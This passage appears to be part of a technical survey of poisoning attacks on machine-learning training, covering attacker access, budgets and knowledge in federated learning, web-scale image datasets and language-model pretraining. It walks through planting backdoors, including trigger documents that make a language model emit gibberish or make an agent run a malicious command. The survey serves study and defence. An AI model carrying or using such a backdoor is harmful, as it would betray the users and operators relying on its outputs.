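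The 2025 paper also compares control of inputs with control of labels on one task. A classifier of retinal scans was learning to recognise a new disease from batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease and could be poisoned. When the attacker could alter images by slightly more than ε = 0.02, about 500 poisoned images brought the guaranteed accuracy below what the classifier had achieved before it saw the new disease. When the attacker could change only labels, it took at least 600, a fifth of the images of the new disease. With control of both, the guaranteed accuracy fell faster. The guarantee is a lower bound, so real attacks may do less damage. The results also depend on ε, so they don't show that controlling inputs is generally more effective than controlling labels.

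Unaltered features help the defender, since a false sensor reading may disagree with neighbouring readings. Small changes spread over a whole image leave no unaltered features for comparison, and human inspection will usually miss them. Some backdoor defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these defences generally assume a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Attackers have since built triggers that move around the image or vary with its content.

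### Whole new examples

The formal counterpart of inserting new examples is the unbounded or arbitrary change. If D is the original training set, the attacker removes a set S of up to n examples and puts an equally large set S̃ in its place:

D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ n

In a substitution attack, the attacker replaces up to n training examples with new ones that need not resemble the originals. A bounded attacker may change every example slightly, while an unbounded attacker with a small n can change a few examples completely. For the same n, substitution allows every change a bounded attacker could make, so the guarantees against it are weaker.

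In the ten-client example, the worst replacement is x = 1 with y = 0. The poisoned client then sends −1, and the average is (9 × 0.2 − 1) / 10 = 0.08. The model still moves in the right direction, but less than half as fast as it would if all ten clients sent +0.2.

That result relies on inputs staying between 0 and 1. If the system accepted x = 100, the update would be −10,000, and one false example would outweigh everyone else's data. Checking that inputs fall in a sensible range is therefore a modest defence. Sosnin and colleagues include such a range in their 2026 definition, and the attacker can insert anything within it. In their 2025 paper, they instead clip every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, because one arbitrary example can otherwise have an unlimited effect on the gradient. The n inserted examples can then shift the sum of the gradients by at most nκ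 per parameter. The guarantee applies only to a model trained with that clipping, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

Anyone who writes text that a model will later train on has this access. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it less than 24 hours later because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. Vassilev and colleagues list both cases and observe that the attackers relied on the models' continual updates, because they crafted their examples after the models were first released.

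An attacker who controls an example's content may not control its label. Nelson and co-workers showed in 2008 how to disable a spam filter with emails full of words that are common in legitimate mail. These emails were correctly labelled as spam, so a label audit would have found no errors, but after training on them the filter began to reject legitimate mail that used the same words.

A defender who holds the data can still filter it, record where each example came from, and use certificates that rely on training separate models on separate parts of the data. However, Khaddaj and co-workers (summarised by Vassilev and colleagues) showed that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A filter that removes every unusual pattern will therefore also remove some that the model should learn.

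In federated learning, only the client can filter its examples, and on a poisoned client the attacker may control the filter.

### Model updates

An attacker who controls the client's software as well as its data can send an update without finding a training example that produces it. If this attacker sends −100 in the ten-client example, the average becomes (1.8 − 100) / 10 = −9.82, compared with 0.08 for the attacker who could only choose the data.

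*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who wants to replace the current parameters w with chosen parameters w* and therefore sends β(w* − w). If β equals the number of clients in the round, the server cancels it when it averages the updates. With ten clients, an attacker who sends −100 is aiming for w = −9.5. The honest clients' updates shift the result slightly, so with a step size of 1 the parameter ends up at −9.32. Late in training, when honest updates are small, the attacker gets closer to the target.

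If the server shortens any update longer than 1 to a length of 1, the −100 becomes −1 and the average becomes 0.08. The data poisoner's −1 was already within the limit, so with this defence both attackers produce the same average.

It does so only because the limit matches the largest update that real data could produce. With a limit of 5, the update poisoner gets an average of −0.32 and the data poisoner still gets 0.08. In a real system, nobody knows the right limit in advance. *RoFL* (2021), a paper on federated learning with hidden updates, recommends 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, which shrinks as training settles. The median is hard to manipulate while fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Setting the limit too high gives the attacker more influence again, while setting it too low slows learning from honest clients.

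The experiments in *RoFL* largely agree with the arithmetic. In one task, 3,383 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 30 selected per round. In the other, 100 clients trained a model to classify photographs, with 40 selected per round. One malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 in the first task and 100 in the second. A suitable limit on update length stopped every single-round attack tried. With several malicious clients per round and the limit in force, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of update poisoning. The paper treats the remaining advantage of update poisoning as small, which is generous for a gap of up to 40%.

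Geometry probably explains some of the remaining difference between poisoning updates and poisoning data. In a model with one parameter, an update can only raise or lower that parameter, so if the update's length is limited, an update poisoner has no more choice than a data poisoner. With millions of parameters, an update poisoner can still choose any direction, while a data poisoner can move the model only in directions that some set of examples produces. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that use this freedom. ALIE shifts the average while keeping each component within the range of honest values, IPM sends updates that point away from the estimated honest direction, and Min-Max keeps its updates close enough to the honest ones to pass distance checks. How much this freedom helps the attacker depends on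 the system. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some personalised federated systems, data poisoning can do whatever false gradients can.

Limits on the length of updates also fail against an attacker who doesn't need long ones. In *RoFL*, a client that took part in every round gradually taught the model to read 7s written in the European style as 1s, despite the limit. Honest clients held few such digits, so their updates did little to correct the error. Plain data poisoning also worked in this setting.

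Sending false model updates takes more than supplying bad training examples, because the attacker has to alter or replace the training program on the device. Lyu and colleagues think this is more likely among businesses that train a model together than among phone owners, who have less skill and computing power.

An attacker with this access can skip any defence that the client is supposed to run, including data filters and the clipping of each example's gradient. The server can still apply robust aggregation and limit the length of updates, but secure aggregation interferes with both because the server then sees only the sum of the updates. The protocol in *RoFL* requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the hidden update is short enough without revealing anything else about it. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

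### The server, the training code or the starting weights

An attacker who controls the federated server can set w directly to any value and ignore the ten clients. Lyu and colleagues add that a malicious server can tamper with the training process and control what each participant sees of the shared model. Robust aggregation offers no protection because the attacker controls the aggregation step.

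Control of the training code can be nearly as powerful and much harder to notice. The attacker might be a cloud company that trains models for customers, or a programmer who maintains a widely used library. Vassilev and colleagues describe DropoutAttack, which manipulates dropout, a routine step that temporarily switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. The attacker biases which units are switched off to lower accuracy on chosen classes, even though every example and label is genuine. Other attackers build a backdoor into the network's structure.

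A supplier of starting weights has less control, because the victim trains the model further. In the one-parameter model, a bad starting value would do little lasting harm, since honest examples would pull w back. The harm is more likely to last in a large network. People who download a model often retrain only its last few layers, and researchers have designed latent backdoors to survive that retraining. Developers train language models in several stages, so a supplier has several places to intervene.

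Filtering the data and auditing its labels do not stop these attackers, because their attacks work even when the data is clean. The defender can still examine the finished model, which in principle works regardless of how the backdoor was inserted. One method trains a second model to recognise backdoored networks, but it needs thousands of specially trained networks to learn from. Once the defender has found a backdoor, retraining or removing parts of the network may weaken it. Verifying the training program directly is difficult because training is partly random. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness to poisoning in the supply chain a critical open problem.

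Certificates against data poisoning do not protect against backdoored starting weights. The 2025 method by Sosnin and colleagues can prove that a prediction would stay the same if someone poisoned up to n examples. It assumes that the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size are fixed and beyond the attacker's control. If the starting weights already contain a backdoor that survives training, the certified prediction may be the one the attacker wanted.

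## How much of the data, or how many participants, can the attacker control?

In the ten-client example, one client that sent −100 lowered the average update to −9.82. In a large cross-device round with 5,000 clients, the same −100 would lower the average by only 0.02. The attacker has the same access in both rounds, but its budget, the number or fraction of examples or clients it controls, is much smaller in the larger one. If the server takes a plain mean, the attacker can make up for a small budget by sending a larger number. If the server limits the length of each update, the attacker can't do this, so the budget matters a great deal.

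Researchers state an attacker's budget as a fraction of the training examples, a count of examples, a fraction of the clients, an amount of data per client, or a sum of money. Converting between a fraction and a count of examples requires the size of the training set. For example, 1% of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, is 500 images, while 1% of a collection of 400 million web images is 4 million.

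Knowing the size of the training set and the attacker's share of the clients may not be enough to work out the attacker's share of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided FEMNIST, a set of about 670,000 images of handwritten characters, among 34,000 clients, so each held about 20 images. An attacker with 0.1% of the clients has 34 of them, and if those 34 hold the usual amount of data, the attacker also has 0.1% of the images. But nobody outside a client can see how much data it holds. If each compromised client holds 100 times the average, the 34 clients have 68,000 poisoned images, about 9% of the enlarged training set. In some tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each compromised client 20,000 poisoned images, so that 0.1% of the clients held slightly more images than all the others together. Training on more false labels made those clients' updates larger and more harmful, even though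 the mean still counted each update only once.

### The case for small budgets in federated learning

Before 2021, researchers who studied untargeted attacks on federated learning typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared this with Google's keyboard for Android, which had about a billion installations. The leading attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, which for the keyboard would be about 250 million phones.

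They doubt that anyone could control so many. Update poisoning requires control of the devices themselves, so the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, pay for access to a network of hacked ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker must then stay hidden from malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. An attacker with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also take over the server, which most research on federated poisoning assumes the attacker can't do.

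Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore argue for assuming that attackers control at most 0.01% of clients for update poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the device. For the keyboard, these limits come to 100,000 phones and a million phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting staff. The limits are informed guesses at an order of magnitude, based on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists.

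The limits apply to the only two of the eight attackers that they consider realistic. One poisons the data once, before training, and sees neither the model's parameters nor its outputs. The other sends false updates, sees the current model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and revises the attack during training.

With the plain mean as the aggregation rule, they report these accuracies:

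| Data set | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can make the plain mean take any value, but Shejwalkar and colleagues later concluded that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice. They attribute this to the server selecting so few clients in each round that most rounds include no attacker.

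The figures support a weaker conclusion. Losing ten percentage points on FEMNIST is serious by the paper's own standard, since Shejwalkar and colleagues elsewhere call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. Later in the paper, they also give different FEMNIST results, in which data poisoning does more damage than update poisoning (a loss of about 5 points against 2), the reverse of the earlier results. Some of the budgets are also hard to interpret. For CIFAR10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure presumably describes an average rate of attack and not a possible number of attackers.

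The measure of accuracy matters even more, because Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. Under the plain mean, one enormous false update stops the model from learning further. The table may therefore show the model's accuracy before the attacker's first turn, which helps only a defender who notices the damage and restores an earlier copy.

Their case is much stronger for servers that use a simple defence. They tested norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. Within the proposed budgets, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point against any of these defences. In most settings the same was true when the attacker had 1% of the clients. They also ran one test for 5,000 rounds, with false updates from 0.1% of the clients, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum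 and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points.

Norm bounding takes about as much computation as the mean, while Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates. If realistic attacker budgets are this small, a server with thousands of clients per round has little reason to use Multi-Krum. Limiting how much data each client may train on also worked well against data poisoning, because it stopped a small share of clients from supplying a large share of the examples.

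Percentages this small are meaningless for a group of ten hospitals, where the smallest possible budget is one hospital, or 10%. For the cross-silo setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues instead argue that update poisoning is unlikely because the institutions have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. They measure the budget for data poisoning as a share of the people who supply data to the institutions, and in their tests such poisoning had no effect even on the plain mean. That result covers a few dishonest patients or customers, but the institutions still depend on the contracts alone for protection from one another.

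The argument also covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite the best defences. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, had already found that a single poisoned update may be enough. We can therefore infer little about backdoors from a limit of 0.01%.

The argument also depends on the service keeping out fake accounts, which may cost far less to create than a phone costs to buy. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it means the proposed limits don't apply to a service that hasn't fixed the problem.

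Researchers still often assume that the attacker controls a large share of the participants. In 2025 Khan and colleagues gave the attacker 20% of the clients in most of their experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. They note, however, that a large cross-device system limits how many clients an attacker can control.

### What an attacker could buy for $60

Poisoning data from the open web can be much cheaper than controlling phones. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied collections of captioned images that are too large, or too restricted by copyright, for their makers to distribute directly. The makers instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later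 users receive from it, though the captions on the list stay the same.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections, for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Older collections were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs from 2014.

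To test whether such budgets were large enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a particular picture to a category they had chosen. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a particular picture as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

The price per image depends on which images the attacker needs. The cheapest 40,000 cost $60 in total, or about 0.15 cents each. For the training experiment, Carlini and colleagues needed images with suitable captions and chose them from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. That could be as much as a dollar per image, several hundred times the cheapest rate.

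They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. After they warned the collections' maintainers, six collections began to include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image so that users can reject any file that has changed. Checking fingerprints blocks the attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints.

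Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could get false text into 6.5% of its English articles. They doubt anyone would reach that figure, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive users.

### Fractions and counts

Until recently, researchers who poisoned language models' training data usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the total, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents, which makes larger models appear harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model.

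The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The intended backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

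Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. They judged success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

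The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in their other experiments. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They then fine-tuned a finished chatbot to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

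A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Something similar happened in the *RoFL* experiments, where honest clients had too few European-style 7s to correct what the model had wrongly learned about them. Clean data still has some effect, though. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

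An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall quality does compete with the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens of several language models and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where the exponent a is not a whole number. Both C and a change with the size of the model and the length of training, so even here the fraction doesn't determine the damage by itself.

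The fractional exponent is surprising because simple theory gives a = 2. A small poisoned fraction ε shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum of a smooth loss function the loss grows with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent can be fractional only if something breaks this smoothness. They suggest the cause is data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In their mathematical model, values above t occur with probability t to the power −q. The exponent a is then q/(q + 2) if the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q if examples become plentiful first. For q = 3, a is 0.6 in the first case and about 1.33 in the second. Cutting the poisoned fraction to a tenth would then reduce the damage about fourfold or about twentyfold, respectively, compared with a hundredfold when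 a = 2.

### When 250 documents are not enough

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor in a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive later stages and whether more complicated behaviour would require more documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the first stage of training for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then trained each model further on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command when it met a trigger. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the command at least once.

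With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, it did so on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% with a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was harder to teach and had to survive more training. The documents were also much shorter: the poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680. About 2,100 of the shorter documents contain as many tokens as 250 of the longer ones, so even a budget stated as a number of documents is ambiguous.

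The same number of poisoned documents also produced different results in models of different sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, so chance could explain much of the variation. When they trained the largest model three times at the 0.1% rate, the results for the same trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

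Getting documents into a training set also takes many failed attempts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting comments on stored copies of web pages to estimate how often the text would reach a language model's training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they didn't test how many sites would block it.

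They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of its training tokens were poisoned, it preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. When 0.001% were poisoned, the difference was 11 points. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, then reduced both differences to between two and three points. An attacker who needs an effect in the finished product may therefore have to poison much more data than the results before tuning suggest, or may not succeed at all.

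Even when the model and the budget stay the same, an attack's success depends on its target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel 100 particular pictures of planes. They tried all nine wrong labels for each picture, with a budget of 1% of the training images, and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The average does not show that a 1% budget was more than enough for some pictures and too little for others.

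### Worst-case and realistic budgets

Attacks with realistic budgets looked weak in the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues and strong in those of Souly and colleagues. The attackers' different goals probably explain most of this. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to outweigh many honest updates, but almost no honest data counteracts an attack that trains the model to respond to a rare trigger. Evidence that 0.01% of clients can do little general harm is therefore no reason to stop testing for backdoors at that budget.

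There are still good reasons to test defences against attackers who control a large share of the data or participants. Estimates of that share may be wrong, and control can suddenly become easier to gain. A flaw in a popular app could give one attacker millions of phones at once, and a defence designed for an attacker with 0.01% of participants might then fail. Barreno and colleagues' principle that overestimating an attacker is the safer mistake applies to the attacker's share as well as to their knowledge.

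But overestimating the attacker's share can lead to a defence that reduces accuracy for honest users even when nobody attacks. With no attack, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR10 in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, while the plain mean and norm bounding both reached 86.6%. Assuming a large share can also exaggerate the differences between defences. With 10% of FEMNIST clients compromised, norm bounding held up better than the trimmed mean, but with 1% the two were nearly equal, so a company that expects at most 1% would learn little from the comparison at 10%.

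The right budget therefore depends on the system. Assuming that the attacker controls 20% of participants is extreme for a billion phones but ordinary for five hospitals, where it means one dishonest participant. For a phone service, it makes sense to test at 0.01% and 0.1%, then raise the budget until the defence fails, to show the margin for error. For web text, the tester should fix the number and length of poisoned documents and state the size of the training set, because a small percentage can still be a dangerous number of documents. For example, if an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain.

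## What does the attacker know about the model, the data and the defence?

Knowing what a filter looks for can reduce the number of documents an attacker needs to plant. If a filter removes 99% of an attacker's documents, the attacker probably doesn't know what it looks for, and would have to plant 25,000 to get 250 through. An attacker who did know might write 250 documents that all get through.

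The attacker's knowledge can also decide whether an attack has any effect. Suppose four honest clients report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for one parameter, and a fifth client wants to make the result as low as possible. The server uses Krum, which picks the update with the closest neighbours. If the attacker sends 0.5, Krum picks 1.0, as it does if the attacker sends −54.4. If the attacker sends 0.8, Krum picks 0.8. To choose 0.8, the attacker has to know the aggregation rule and roughly what the honest clients will send. The attacker needs to know much less if the server uses the plain mean. An attacker who aims for −10 and guesses that the honest values average 1 will send −54, which brings the mean to −9.92.

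### What there is to know

Most threat models first specify whether the attacker knows the model's parameters. A white-box attacker sees the current parameters and can therefore compute which small change would do the most damage.

An attacker may know the victim's model architecture and training algorithm without ever seeing the model's parameters, because many companies use published designs.

Features are the measurements the model uses, such as pixels. A malware detector may combine system calls, which anyone can observe by running a program, with reputation scores that the vendor keeps private.

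An attacker may have all of the training examples, some of them, or only similar ones from elsewhere. In federated learning, an attacker may also know the other clients' updates. An ordinary client never sees these, but an attacker who controls several clients can compute the updates they would have sent honestly and use them to estimate the others.

The last item is the defence: whether there is one, how it works and where its thresholds lie.

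An attacker can know some parts of a system and not others, in almost any combination. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector whose architecture is public, whose training data is private and comes from customers' computers, and whose features are only partly public. Neither "white box" nor "black box" describes someone who attacks such a system.

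The most knowledgeable attacker is the one Sosnin and colleagues assume in their 2026 work on certificates. This attacker knows the training data, the architecture, all the settings, the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the parameters at every step. Hardly anyone outside the training team could know all that, but the assumption is reasonable for a certificate because a guarantee against this attacker also covers anyone who can make the same changes and knows less.

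### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who lacks the real model can collect data similar to the victim's and use it to train a substitute, called a surrogate. The attacker then designs poisoned examples that damage the surrogate and hopes they will damage the real model too. If they do, researchers say the attack transfers.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this depends on. Suppose the attacker can move a poisoned example by a small distance ε. The best direction is the gradient of the attacker's objective, along which the damage to the real model grows fastest. The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient and moves the example along that instead. To a first approximation, the added damage is

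ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the gradient for the real model, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the two point the same way, the surrogate works as well as the real model. At 60 degrees the attacker does half the damage, and at 90 degrees none. The length of g depends only on the real model and measures how vulnerable that model is to any attacker.

Demontis and colleagues also identified the smoothness of the surrogate's loss as a factor. An attacker who follows the gradient of a jagged loss tends to get stuck on a small local peak.

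One study tested poisoning on a classifier that tells handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 honest training images and poisoned images making up as much as 20% of the total. The attackers used simple surrogates, such as linear classifiers, with strong or weak regularization. The attacks generally transferred best when the surrogate was about as complex as the target. In a second test, on photographs of faces, the surrogate's complexity made no clear difference, probably because the training sets were small.

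Random forests resisted the transferred attacks quite well, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd examples without changing their other predictions. However, the test was not very demanding, because the neural networks faced only attacks designed for simpler models. Efficient methods for ruining a neural network's overall accuracy by poisoning did not yet exist.

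### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues wanted a description fine enough to cover attackers with partial knowledge. They call it FAIL, after its four dimensions:

- **Features:** the set of features that the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to design the poisoned examples, which may differ from the victim's.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples available to the attacker, which may be all of the victim's, some of them, or a separate collection.
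- **Leverage:** the set of features that the attacker can modify.

Features, algorithm and instances describe what the attacker knows, which determines how closely the attacker's surrogate resembles the real model. Leverage describes what the attacker can change. Compromised sensors, for instance, can falsify some readings but not others. An attacker may be able to read a feature without being able to modify it. For example, anyone can look up the details of a software flaw in a public database, but only the database's editors can change them.

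To help researchers apply the model, Suciu and colleagues wrote questions for each dimension. Which features could the defender keep secret, and could the attacker obtain their exact values? Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, how the victim trains it, and the resulting parameters? Does the attacker know enough examples to train a good classifier? Which features can the attacker modify, and with what side effects? For instance, someone who posts tweets to change how often a word appears also changes the number of tweets.

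For each published attack, they then checked whether the paper stated any limits on the attacker in each dimension and, if so, whether it tested the attack under those limits. None of the nine attacks they reviewed had both stated and tested limits in all four dimensions. Five, including a well-known poisoning attack on support vector machines (a type of classifier), relied on the unstated assumption that the attacker could modify every feature.

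For defences, Suciu and colleagues asked whether the method relies on keeping something secret and whether it makes an attack harder to carry out. They concluded that RONI, the accuracy-based filter by Nelson and colleagues, assumes the training set is secret, and that its designers had not considered an attacker who knows enough in the other dimensions. In their own tests on a malware detector, RONI caught none of the poisoned examples. Each example did little harm alone, but together they changed the prediction that the attacker was targeting.

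FAIL has no dimension for the attacker's budget or knowledge of the defence. Suciu and colleagues treat both as constraints on attack design, so a full attacker profile has to state them separately.

### What happened when attackers knew less

StingRay, the attack in these experiments, makes a model misclassify one chosen input while leaving its other predictions largely intact. The attacker cannot choose labels, so StingRay starts from examples that already have the label the attacker wants and makes them slightly more like the chosen input.

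Suciu and colleagues tried it on a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 target images and up to 64 poisoned images per target. They also tried it on a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps, with 1,717 targets and up to 425 poisoned apps (0.5% of the training set) per target. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the victim's model.

| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware classifier |
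|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 63% to 71% | 3% to 12% |
| The exact architecture or algorithm | 65% to 67% | 33% to 35% |
| Some or all of the training examples | 62% to 69% | 21% to 29% |
| The ability to modify some features | 70% to 78% | 32% |

Hiding the architecture of the image classifier made little difference. The attacker's own network had fewer layers or units, but it measured the similarity between pictures in much the same way as the victim's.

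Hiding features protected the malware classifier far better than anything else. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. These attackers could not tell that they would fail, because the attack worked on their own surrogate models in more than three quarters of cases.

Hiding features from the attacker protected the image classifier much less than the malware classifier, perhaps because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and a cropped photograph usually still shows most of the object. An app's permissions and web addresses may carry information that its other features don't. The comparison is rough because the experiments hid different amounts from the two attackers. For instance, the image attacker always had at least 70% of the victim's training examples, while the malware attacker sometimes had none.

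### Why a weaker attacker sometimes did better

The attack on the image classifier succeeded most often, 78% of the time, when the attacker could modify only 75% of each image. It succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker could modify the whole image. Suciu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to discarding some of the changes, which made the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group.

The restriction itself cannot have helped, because an attacker who can modify every pixel can also leave a quarter of them alone. The best attack on the whole image is therefore at least as good as the best attack on part of it. But StingRay is a heuristic, a procedure that usually produces good poisoned examples but does not search for the best possible ones. With the whole image available, it apparently made changes that weakened the attack.

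Chance may also have played a part. When the attacker knew everything about the victim, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on the attacker's own copy of the model and 70% of the time on the victim's. Suciu and colleagues traced this 8-point difference to randomness in the software, and the gap between the restricted and unrestricted attackers is no larger.

Demontis and colleagues similarly found that, in some of their poisoning tests, an attack designed on a surrogate did more damage than one designed on the real model. They suggest that the surrogate's smoother surface can lead the search past a poor local peak to a better one. An attacker with full knowledge could have trained and used the same surrogate.

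The success rate of a heuristic attack is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. A researcher who tests a defence against a fully informed attacker should also run the attacks available to less informed attackers and report whichever does the most damage. Sosnin and colleagues avoid the problem by encoding the whole training process as one optimisation problem and solving it exactly. The solution is provably the worst attack within the stated limits, so restricting the attacker can never appear to make the attack stronger. The method takes so much computation that they have demonstrated it only on small linear models.

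### Knowing the defence

A defence-aware attacker does not need to see any parameters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems that browse the web, this attacker knows what information the defence receives and how it decides, but cannot access its weights.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on filtering the documents that a language model looks up when it answers a question, distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, the attacker is unaware of the filter. At the second, the attacker knows the filter's design but not its settings. At the third, the attacker also knows which model the filter uses to compare documents, and at the highest, the attacker knows everything, including the thresholds. *TRIS* tests only the lower two levels and calls this the most important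 limitation of its evaluation.

The case for testing against informed attackers rests partly on a study of data sanitization. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five filters, each of which discarded the 5% of examples in each class that looked most unusual. One filter measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, another its distance from its nearest neighbours, and a third how badly a model trained on all the data fitted it. The filters stopped every existing attack they tried, none of which was designed to evade a filter.

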